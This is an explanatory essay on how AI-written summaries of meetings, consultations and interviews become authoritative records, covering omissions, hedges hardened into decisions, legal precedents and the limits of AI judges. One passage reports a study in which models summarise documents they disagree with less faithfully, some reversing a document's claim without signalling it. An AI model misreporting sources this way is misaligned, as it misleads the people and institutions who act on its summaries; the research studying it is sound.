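# When machine-written summaries become the authoritative record of human intent

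## How a summary comes to stand for what was said

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer one. Institutions depend on summaries because hardly anyone has time to replay a meeting or reread an interview before acting on it. For most of history, people such as secretaries, junior doctors and police officers wrote them. In the past few years, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over a growing share of this work. They draft consultation notes for doctors and minutes for company secretaries, and condense asylum interviews for immigration officials. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also summarise their own instructions when a task becomes too long for their working memory.

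Most of these summaries are a convenience, and an error in one does little harm. Problems arise when a summary describes what a person wanted, decided or reported, and others hold that person to words that somebody else, or a piece of software, may have chosen.

### An example and some terms

In an invented example, a manager says in a meeting, "let's probably hold off on renewing unless legal clears the clause by Friday." A note-taking program's summary of the meeting includes the line "Decision: contract will not be renewed."

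The manager's sentence is the source statement, meaning what a person said or wrote before anyone condensed it. The operative text is the text that people or systems act on, even if it differs from the source statement. If a procurement officer who missed the meeting reads the summary and lets the contract lapse, the summary has become the operative text. The authoritative record is the text that the institution treats as settling what someone said, decided or wanted. In many offices that would be the minutes the team approves a week later. The operative text and the authoritative record are often the same document, but they can differ. The officer may act on a summary that nobody has approved, and the approved minutes may state the manager's condition correctly only after the contract has lapsed.

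Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports, with the same meaning. It differs from truth, so if a patient tells a doctor something medically impossible, a faithful note reports that the patient said it. The line about the contract is unfaithful in several ways. It omits the condition and the deadline, adds a decision that the remark alone does not support, and changes the remark's force, which is how firmly and in what role someone said it.

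### From speech to later use

Several steps separate the manager's remark from the lapsed contract. If the source was spoken, software transcribes it. A model then condenses the text. A named person or body may approve the draft, which is called sign-off. Someone stores one or more of these texts, and later a reader, who often wasn't present, acts on whichever one is at hand. The law firm White & Case points out in *When every word is recorded* that one meeting may now produce a recording, a machine transcript, an AI summary and formal minutes, each with its own wording, attribution and tone. In a dispute, it may be unclear which of them is the authoritative record.

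Some meaning is lost before summarising begins. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, observed and interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in autumn 2024. All had used AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the written note. Fourteen described notes that lacked things the doctor and patient had understood without saying them. When a patient points and says it hurts "here", the audio doesn't record where. One doctor discussed weight loss and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and the note omitted it. The figures count doctors who raised the problem, so they give no error rate, and the tools are two years old. A newer scribe with access to the patient's chart might supply the cancer, but it still could not tell from audio where a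 patient pointed.

The summary then includes only part of what was said. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, treats selective omission as a form of bias in its own right, even when every remaining sentence is accurate. Each later step relies on what the previous one passed on. A manager who approves the notes from memory may notice that a condition is missing, but a procurement officer who receives them has nothing to compare them with unless someone has kept the transcript and made it easy to open.

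### How a language model writes a summary

A language model's developer first trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then trains it further towards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. To summarise a meeting, a program gives the model the transcript and an instruction. The model then generates the summary one token at a time, computing which tokens are likely to come next given the transcript and the words so far. The transcript heavily influences these predictions, so the summary is usually a recognisable account of the meeting. But no step in this process compares a finished sentence with the passage it reports. A vendor can add such a check afterwards.

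Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard training and testing reward plausible guesses over admissions of uncertainty, so models guess as students do on a hard exam. Their argument is about factual errors, but it plausibly extends to ambiguous remarks in a transcript, where a model may report a decision rather than say it is unclear whether the group made one.

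There is also direct evidence that a model can read a source correctly and still misreport it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. They then asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarize the documents. Under a plain instruction, every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In one open model, Tulu-3 70B, much of the drop in faithfulness came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On safety-related topics, its summaries were faithful 90.9% of the time before that stage and 36.3% after it. In 46.9% of cases, the later version reported the opposite of the document's claim, with no sign of the change.

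These documents were deliberately provocative, and many presented misinformation or social bias as the conclusion of a large study. On political, historical and other subjects where the models had no firm position, every model scored at least 86.6% under the same plain instruction. The results therefore can't be used as an error rate for ordinary meetings. But the larger and more heavily trained models generally had wider gaps, so greater capability does not by itself make summaries more faithful. The problem could arise in everyday use, for example when a patient reports something that conflicts with medical knowledge.

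### How a summary gains authority

A summary becomes authoritative because of what people do, not because of anything in its text. They may formally adopt it, lose or destroy the original, or gradually stop checking the original.

Formal adoption means a signature or a vote. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, every company must record minutes of its directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years. Once the chairman of that meeting or the next one has authenticated the minutes, they are evidence of the proceedings. The practice goes back at least to the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845*, under which the chairman signed each entry in the company's books and every court had to receive the signed entry as evidence. Under both statutes, a director can challenge the minutes with other evidence, but is at a disadvantage because the minutes already count as evidence.

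A signature can likewise make a summary count as a person's own statement. In *Palermo v. United States* (1959), the defence in a tax case wanted to challenge a witness using a 600-word memorandum, in which a government agent had summarised parts of a three-and-a-half-hour interrogation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the law did not require the government to hand it over, because it was not the witness's own statement. The witness had to have written and signed the text or otherwise adopted it, or it had to be a nearly word-for-word record made at the time. Justice Frankfurter's reason applies to any summary: "Distortion can be a product of selectivity". He thought it would be unfair to confront witnesses with an investigator's choice of their words. The same memorandum could have counted as the witness's statement if he had signed it as his own account.

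FBI agents who interviewed the eyewitnesses to a 1974 bank robbery took rough notes, mostly key words and phrases. Within days they dictated reports from the notes on the bureau's standard form, the FD-302. They checked the typed reports and then threw the notes away, as was routine. In *United States of America v. Kevin Harrison* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that the notes would have been the only solid proof of a discrepancy if a defendant suspected a mistake. The witness had prepared for trial by reading the report, and an agent who had missed an honest error when checking it was unlikely to remember the error on the stand. The court held that agents must keep such notes in future, but it declined to impose full sanctions in this case.

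*Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (Clifford Chance, 2026) advises companies to have the board approve its minutes at the next meeting and then delete the AI transcripts and summaries behind them, unless litigation or some other duty requires keeping them. George Washington University's *Using AI in GW Meetings* likewise tells staff to discard source materials and AI drafts under the university's retention schedule. The law firm worries that a rough machine text might be mistaken for the formal record or surface in a lawsuit. That concern is reasonable, since an unchecked transcript can also be wrong. But after the deletion nobody can show that the approved minutes departed from the meeting, so their accuracy depends on how carefully someone checked them beforehand.

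A summary can come to stand for the original through habit, without anyone voting to adopt it or deleting the original. The original stays on file, but readers stop opening it. The clearest current worry concerns asylum claims in the UK, where the Home Office has a tool that summarises applicants' interviews for the officials who decide their cases. *Legal Opinion*, commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found no way for officials to trace a summary back to the interview and no clear guidance telling them to consider all the original material. Applicants do not see the summary, so they cannot correct it. The opinion identifies a risk from public documents and does not establish how often officials skip the interview. But it shows how the interview record can keep its formal status while officials rely on the summary to decide cases.

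### The human record before AI

None of these routes depends on AI, and the human-written records that took them were often poor. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the talk at the bedside with the notes, which junior doctors usually write. Of 1,230 points that mattered directly to the patient's care, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with recordings of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics. Only 31 of the notes accurately reflected what was said about the issues patients had raised.

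Police statements also misreport what witnesses said. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) compared recordings of 15 interviews with witnesses and victims in England and Wales with the statements officers wrote from them. All 15 statements contained errors, though each interviewee had signed theirs as accurate. One witness said that they "couldn't hear what was being said", but the officer wrote that they recalled the conversation. In another statement, the officer added "There were no obstructions to my view", which the witness never said. Fifteen cases, mostly thefts, are too few for a general rate, but they show that an interviewee's signature does not guarantee accuracy. Courts nonetheless tended to treat such statements as though witnesses had dictated them. RealClearInvestigations makes the same complaint about the FD-302, the FBI's interview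 report, in *Is an FBI Interview a G-Man's License to Lie Later?* (2019). Prosecutors hold interviewees to the report even though it is two steps removed from the conversation.

Given these findings, the fair comparison for an AI summary is the note a tired intern or busy constable would have written, because a perfect transcript is usually unavailable.

### What changes with machines

The most obvious change is that many more conversations now leave a written record. Paying someone to take minutes costs money, so most conversations never had any. Software removes most of that cost, and remarks that once vanished now leave a text that someone can later find and act on. Direct counts of these summaries are scarce. The law firm Fasken, in *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), cites a Nasdaq survey in which drafting executive summaries (67%) and summarising documents or background materials (65%) were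 the most common uses of AI in board work. The survey shows that the practice has become ordinary, but it does not measure how many summaries people rely on. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a conceptual paper on voice-driven AI, argues that workers are losing the power to determine what their own actions mean in an organisation's memory. The paper offers no measurements, but its concern would be familiar to a manager who finds a passing remark listed under "Decision".

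Machine-written summaries also read differently from human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by humans and by five leading models, using raters who didn't know who wrote which. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but the GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher than the human ones for coherence. Model summaries used a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, and their style varied little between developers. The study used documents and video, so the size of the gap may differ for meetings or consultations. The mismatch between polish and accuracy is worrying because a smooth, uniform style gives readers fewer cues about which summaries to double-check. Among the interns Treloar and colleagues studied, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, but colleagues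 on a ward can learn whose notes need checking.

Finally, the model that writes the summary did not take part in the conversation. A human note-taker can interrupt to ask whether "hold off" means "cancel", and can answer questions about it a month later. The AI scribes that Huang and colleagues studied could only listen. A reader can question the model afterwards, but its answer is new text generated from the same transcript, not a memory of the conversation. The human safeguard was never strong, as the D.C. Circuit observed of agents under cross-examination. It may now be weakening further, because the people who were present no longer take the notes. Five of the 17 Toronto doctors reported that they remembered patients' cases less well when a scribe did the writing.

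### What was said, meant and agreed

In the contract example, a good recording can settle what the manager said. What the manager meant is harder to establish, because "hold off" could mean letting the contract lapse or just waiting to sign, and "probably" could express doubt or only politeness. What the meeting agreed also depends on other people and on whether the manager had the power to decide alone.

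A summary can misreport what was said, what the speaker meant or what the group agreed to, while getting the other two right. The notes may quote the manager's "hold off" exactly, but an officer who takes it to mean "cancel" still acts against the manager's wishes if the manager only wanted a delay. Or the notes may report both the words and their meaning correctly but put them under the heading "Decisions" when two colleagues had objected and the discussion had moved on, so that only the agreement is misreported. Conversely, if the manager later asked "so we're dropping it?" and everyone with a say answered yes, "contract will not be renewed" correctly reports the agreement but misreports the earlier remark.

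AI summaries can drop hedges like "probably". In one set of tests with business AI agents, reported in *EAIR* (2026), 137 of 146 first-step summaries erased a manager's hedge. Errors about agreement can also have legal consequences. Clifford Chance warns of AI records that show an apparent decision about the workforce while the board is still weighing its options, which could prematurely trigger a duty to consult employees' representatives.

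Each kind of error also needs a different person to correct it. Anyone with the recording can check the words. Only the manager can explain what they meant by "hold off," and only while they still remember. Whether the group agreed is for its members to say, under their rules about who can commit the group to a decision. If nobody replied to the remark, the transcript doesn't show whether they agreed.

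## Checking a summary against its source

If someone has kept the recording or transcript, a reader can check a summary against it. Researchers who measure faithfulness check in two directions. They search the summary for anything the source does not support, often called hallucinations, and search the source for important points that the summary leaves out, called omissions.

### Claim by claim

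Suppose the contract meeting went on longer. The manager says that the contract ends on 30 June and that the supplier has offered a 5% discount, then adds, "let's probably hold off on renewing unless legal clears the clause by Friday." A colleague, Priya, says she will contact legal today. The summary reads: "The contract ends on 30 June and the supplier has offered a 5% discount. Decision: contract will not be renewed. Priya will contact legal today."

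The checker splits the summary into claims, each small enough to be either right or wrong. For each claim, they find the closest passage in the transcript and judge whether it supports the claim.

| Claim in the summary | Closest passage in the transcript | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The contract ends on 30 June | The manager gives this date | Yes |
| The supplier has offered a 5% discount | The manager mentions the offer | Yes |
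| The decision is not to renew | "let's probably hold off on renewing unless..." | No |
| Priya will contact legal today | Priya says so | Yes |

Rate of unsupported claims = unsupported claims ÷ all claims in the summary = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

This part of the check cannot find the missing deadline, because no claim in the summary mentions it. So the checker returns to the transcript, lists the facts that matter and looks for each one in the summary. Here the list might have six entries: the end date, the discount, the manager's leaning towards holding off, the exception if legal clears the clause, the Friday deadline and Priya's task. The summary includes the date, the discount and the task, but it omits the exception and the deadline and presents the manager's leaning as a firm decision.

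Omission rate = missing important facts ÷ all important facts in the source = 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

Both results depend on how the checker counts. Splitting the "Decision" line into two claims (that there was a decision, and that it was not to renew) gives 2 out of 5, or 40%. Counting sentences gives 1 out of 3, and counting whole summaries gives 1 out of 1.

The hard part of checking for omissions is deciding which facts matter. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading AI models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.66 with a written grading guide, but that test used a different pair of models and a different set of details. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional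 Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, drew up a separate list of what matters for each kind of document. The list for meetings covers opinions, reports, decisions, proposals and factual information.

Machine summaries are commonly compared with human-written ones instead of the source, which assumes that the human version is right. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a concise note may rightly leave things out, but some discrepancies were plain errors.

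### From sentences to whole notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 50 doctors compared 450 clinical notes written by GPT-4 with the transcripts of mock GP consultations. The researchers believed it was the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes at the time. The notes came from 18 experiments, each of which used a different prompt or workflow to produce 25 notes. Two doctors read each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained an unsupported addition. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

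These percentages have different denominators, which makes omissions look less common than they were. The average note had about 29 sentences and the average transcript about 110. Each note therefore had an average of 0.4 unsupported additions and 3.8 omissions, so omissions were about nine times as common. The doctors rated 44% of the additions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. There were still more major omissions (286) than major additions (84). The 3.45% is also lower than the omission rate defined above would be, because its denominator includes greetings and other remarks that no one would expect in a note.

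A simple calculation turns the sentence rate into a rate for whole notes. Suppose that each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing an unsupported addition, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 sentences of a note are free of them is (1 − 0.0147) multiplied by itself 30 times, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

An error rate that sounds negligible for a sentence therefore puts an error in more than a third of notes.

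In practice errors cluster, which lowers the 36% figure. If the 191 faulty sentences fell at random across the 450 notes, they would affect about 160 of them. If they came in groups of three, they would affect only 64, or 14%. The errors did cluster by experiment. One prompt led to 9 unsupported additions in 25 notes, while a workflow that first extracted a list of facts led to 54, more than a quarter of the study's total. One of the two best set-ups led to 3, so at most 12% of its notes had any. The 36% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

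It is less clear that one error in a summary leads to another. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, using summaries of news and similar texts. They found that an unfaithful sentence hardly changed the odds that the next one would be unfaithful.

A different problem with whole-summary verdicts is that they can be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this rule when they give a whole summary one label. They took four benchmarks (standard test sets) with human labels and had five AI models judge every sentence. If people followed the rule, their labels should track each summary's worst sentence. On two of the benchmarks, the labels tracked the average across sentences more closely, whichever model did the judging. On the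 other two, this held for three of the five models. A reviewer then read 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had labelled faithful, and agreed that 61 were unfaithful. The contract summary, with two correct sentences out of three, could easily be labelled faithful, even though a procurement officer might act on the incorrect one.

Reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation. Some of that range must reflect real differences between tools and tasks, but the rates also depend on what reviewers count as an error. When Fox and colleagues audited three AI scribes, the share of notes with a verified failure fell from 31.3% to 24.8% once they excluded invented identity details and dates.

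### When careful readers disagree

Two careful people can read the same source and summary and still reach different verdicts. Ding and colleagues identify two common reasons.

Ding and colleagues label a summary sentence "out-dependent" if it follows from the source only with the help of outside knowledge. In one of their examples, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call that supported, but a reader who doesn't know that the jacket is awarded for winning the Masters could not.

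In other cases the wording can be read in two ways. One summary described a chemical plant as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports 2007 as the year of the protests, but not as the year of the move. Ding and colleagues label this sentence "ambiguous" and record a verdict for each reading.

The remaining categories cover sentences that the source states outright (explicitly supported), implies (implicitly supported) or contradicts, sentences with no support anywhere (fabricated), and sentences that contain no fact. Two graduate students used this scheme to label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models. The source explicitly supported 61% of the sentences and implicitly supported 13%. About 15% were contradicted or fabricated, 9% depended on outside knowledge and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences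 were clear errors and 16% fell into the two uncertain categories, so its error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 22%, depending on how many of the uncertain sentences are counted as errors.

Similarly, if a patient in a clinic mentions "a water tablet" and the note says "diuretic", most doctors would accept the translation, though it would fail a strict comparison of the texts. If the note named a particular drug, the name would be a guess.

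Ding and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for their annotators. Min and colleagues had three people label each item and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether a summary sentence was faithful, alpha was 0.58 overall and 0.50 for meetings. On whether a listed fact appeared in the summary, it was 0.79. AI helped the annotators with both tasks, including by writing arguments for and against each sentence's faithfulness, which may have made their answers more alike. Still, people seem to agree more easily on whether a specific fact is present than on whether a sentence is faithful.

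Paying people to check summaries doesn't guarantee that they will check them well. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) spent almost £800 to have 124 crowd workers mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error.

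### How well AI judges do

Because human checking is slow and expensive, developers often use an AI judge, a second model that compares the summary with the source and looks for errors. Ding and colleagues tested several on the sentences with a clear right answer. GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages did best. It caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were in fact unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged few sentences but caught only 21% of the unfaithful ones. All the general-purpose models tested did poorly on the uncertain categories, and they usually classed sentences that needed outside knowledge as supported.

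A judge like this can still reduce the work of checking. GPT-5 with web pages classed more than 60% of all sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A human checker could spend most of their time on the remaining sentences.

The wording of the judge's checklist also strongly affects how many summaries pass. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a judge for summaries of conversations. One revision of the judge's checklist added checks for superseded versions reported as final, for misleading omissions, and for jokes, hypotheticals and reported speech treated as literal. All of these checks matter for recording what a speaker meant. After the revision, the judge passed 54.9% of the summaries that human annotators had accepted, down from 78.4%. The judge may have become too strict, or the annotators may have accepted summaries with real distortions,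 which would fit what Zhang and colleagues found about whole-summary labels.

### Why a missing fact is harder to find

Fox and colleagues built the most direct test of how AI judges handle omissions. They corrected clinical notes against the transcript, then made 500 pairs in which one copy of the note had a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered one in 202. They ran eight versions of an AI judge, which differed in what they prompted the model to check, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they ran it once or eight times.

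When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges rated the flawed note below the version without the error in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

In real use there is no error-free version of the note to compare with, and the judges did worse on single notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect notes, a difference that could be noise. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness caught 40% to 42% of the omissions, but also flagged about 32% of the perfect notes.

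Omissions are probably harder for the judge to catch because there is no sentence to check. With a false claim, the judge can search the transcript for a passage that supports or contradicts it. To find an omission, the judge has to go through the whole transcript and decide which missing details matter, since a good note leaves out most of the conversation. Fox and colleagues also cite a possible cause in the design of language models. These models relate pieces of text to one another through a mechanism called attention, and an omission contains no text to attend to. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

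If this explanation is right, a judge should do better when it has specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, a model listed the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, graded how serious each would be to miss, and then checked the note for each fact. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the perfect ones. In the other, a single prompt told the model to list the facts and then check them, with plenty of room to reason first. This caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Extra reasoning also helped an ordinary judge, but less than checking the facts one at a time did.

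Despite these improvements, the better method missed almost two thirds of the flawed notes. It did worst when the deleted fact remained elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding was missing from the examination section but the diagnosis still referred to it. It caught 4 of those 57 cases, and the other method caught none.

Listing facts first helps a model check a note but may not help it write one. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, extracting a list of facts before writing the note raised unsupported additions to 54 and also increased omissions. The two studies used different models, so their results don't conflict.

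*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests a way to detect omissions without searching the summary. The method changes one fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall if the summary reports the fact and change little if it omits it. The test set had 80 meeting summaries that reported a chosen fact and 80 that omitted one. Given a random summary from each group, the method gave the higher omission score to the one with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that only compared texts. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the figure to between 59% and 62%. The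 method also requires someone to choose the fact to test in advance.

### Scores for recent models

In the tests by Min and colleagues, the leading models of 2024 wrote English summaries that were 86% to 89% faithful but contained only 50% to 55% of the listed key facts. Some of these omissions are unavoidable, because a short summary can't include everything.

More recent results are harder to compare. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave the registry records of 200 completed clinical trials to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model summarised every trial three times, for doctors, for patients and for the organisations that pay for treatment, producing 1,800 summaries in total. One annotator scored 51 of them on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for fully faithful. Statistical claims averaged 2.73, balanced reporting 2.71 and factual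 accuracy 2.29. The lowest average, 1.55, was for avoiding unsupported claims, even though the prompts forbade any information from outside the record. An average that low means that at least 45% of the summaries scored a 1 on that aspect. The three models had broadly similar patterns of scores. With a single annotator and 51 summaries the figures are rough, but unsupported claims were clearly common.

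Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an automatic metric that estimates whether the trial record implies each sentence. Its scores were essentially uncorrelated with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). When Williams gave the models related research abstracts as background, the metric rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the metric misses unsupported claims, this rise does not show that the models made fewer.

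The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard of how often models add information when summarising a private set of articles. According to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a second-hand source, the March 2026 rates were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both developers have released newer models since.

These rates are far higher than the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found for GPT-4, partly because they count summaries rather than sentences. If each summary had five sentences and errors were independent, 10.4% of summaries would correspond to about 2.2% of sentences. The articles and the standard of checking also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is more faithful. The leaderboard also counts only additions, so a summary of the contract meeting that dropped the Friday deadline and added nothing would pass.

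## How tentative statements become firm ones

Statements with the same content can differ in force. A manager can suggest not renewing a contract, order it, ask about it, or report that the board has decided against renewal, and a procurement officer should act differently in each case. Hardening is a change of force that makes something tentative, conditional or planned read as settled or done.

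### Seven shifts

The lines below are invented and continue the contract meeting.

| Shift | What someone said | What the summary reads |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "We should probably hold off on renewing." | "The team will hold off on renewing." |
| Dropped condition | "Don't renew unless legal clears the clause by Friday." | "Don't renew." |
| Option becomes choice | "We could switch suppliers, or stay put for a year." | "The team will switch suppliers." |
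| Plan becomes finished act | "I'll contact legal today." | "Priya contacted legal." |
| Ignored retraction | "Cancel the June order. Actually, no, leave it." | "Action: cancel the June order." |
| Report becomes fact | "The supplier told me prices will rise 10%." | "Prices will rise 10%." |
| Dissent becomes consensus | "Omar and Priya want to renew. I don't." | "The team agreed not to renew." |

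Dropping a hedge can change a diagnosis. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray report that described extra empty space behind the breastbone and named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation. A language model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

A summary can also keep a condition or exception but apply it to the wrong thing. In an example from *When Less is More* (2026), a paper on how models compress text, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" became "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny". The exception moved from Thorin to the dwarves. The researchers found that larger models kept the gist better but were less sensitive to such relations.

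When a summary presents an option as a decision, it closes a question that the speaker left open. Presenting a plan as a finished act creates a more practical problem. If the notes say that Priya has contacted legal when she only planned to, nobody will remind her to do it. Retractions are probably easy to miss because they are often shorter than what they cancel. "Cancel the June order" looks like a complete action item, so a summary may include it but leave out the later "Actually, no, leave it", which means nothing by itself.

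If a summary of a manager's message about a price rise leaves out "the supplier told me", the reader can't tell that the claim came from the supplier. The manager may have doubted it and only been passing it on.

Dissent can disappear from a summary without anyone claiming that the group agreed. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a text presenting three perspectives on data privacy and relayed it through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. By the end, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained out of the original three. The texts increasingly described a framework with principles or pillars instead of people who disagreed. In meeting minutes, the equivalent would be writing "the board weighed cost against risk" when two directors had objected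 to the cost.

### Why a factual check can miss the change

A checker who compares how firm each sentence is with its source can catch all seven shifts. Many checks test only whether the summary has the right topic, names, dates and figures, and a summary that makes tentative statements firm can pass all of these checks. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed a 195-word news article 100 times. Only about a third of the 26 details they tracked survived, but a standard measure of similarity in meaning still scored the result at about 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Belem and colleagues tried older software designed to score how certain a text sounds. It gave almost everything a high score and did not reliably detect deliberate changes in certainty.

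Even when people look for changes in certainty, they often disagree. Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge which of two texts expressed more certainty, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.25. Min and colleagues' annotators reached 0.58 when judging whether summary sentences were faithful. The tasks differ, but certainty seems harder to agree on than faithfulness.

The position of a caveat matters as well as its presence. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that summarisers lost the "unverified" status of a claim in 10% to 13% of outputs. Hu also found that a caveat could be kept but lose its force when moved to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

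### How often models overstate their sources

One large study of overstatement concerns scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A generic claim covers a whole category without saying how many of its members the result applies to, such as "parental warmth is protective".
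- A present-tense claim extends a past result to the present, so "did not result in" becomes "does not increase".
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into a recommendation, such as "should be considered".

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained at least one such conclusion. When asked simply to summarise them, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries with one, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 and DeepSeek produced 46. Across all the prompts the researchers tried, the rate for these three models was 26 to 73 percentage points higher than for the abstracts. The Claude models did best, with rates ranging from one point below the abstracts to 20 points above.

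One of the original abstracts reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on specified treatments. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the period, the comparison and the other treatments.

Some of the other changes were milder, such as a move from "was associated" to "is associated", which the study counted as a broader claim even though many readers would not notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The figures therefore measure departures from the source's wording, not how many summaries would mislead a doctor.

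The comparison with human writers is more telling because the researchers applied the same criteria to both. They compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. The gap might be smaller for less careful human writers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that media reports inflate around 30% of scientific findings.

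The odds of a broad conclusion were about 1.9 times as high when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters during training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, but did not test this explanation.

The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier. Belem and colleagues tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and a Flash version of Gemini 3.1, though these are small models rather than their developers' best. The researchers gave them single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to paraphrase, rewrite as news or simplify for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which. Its judgments matched the human consensus better than the average person's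 did.

Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 75.3% of outputs expressed more or less certainty than the source. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Certainty changed most often when models rewrote science as news, partly because Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "scientists have discovered". Even plain paraphrasing of scientific findings changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. These figures show that newer models still tend to overstate, but not whether models have improved since 2025, because the figures include slight shifts and measure certainty rather than the breadth of a conclusion.

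The two studies found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word, as a model does at temperature 0, increased certainty distortion in every model. A low temperature may therefore keep conclusions narrow without keeping them tentative.

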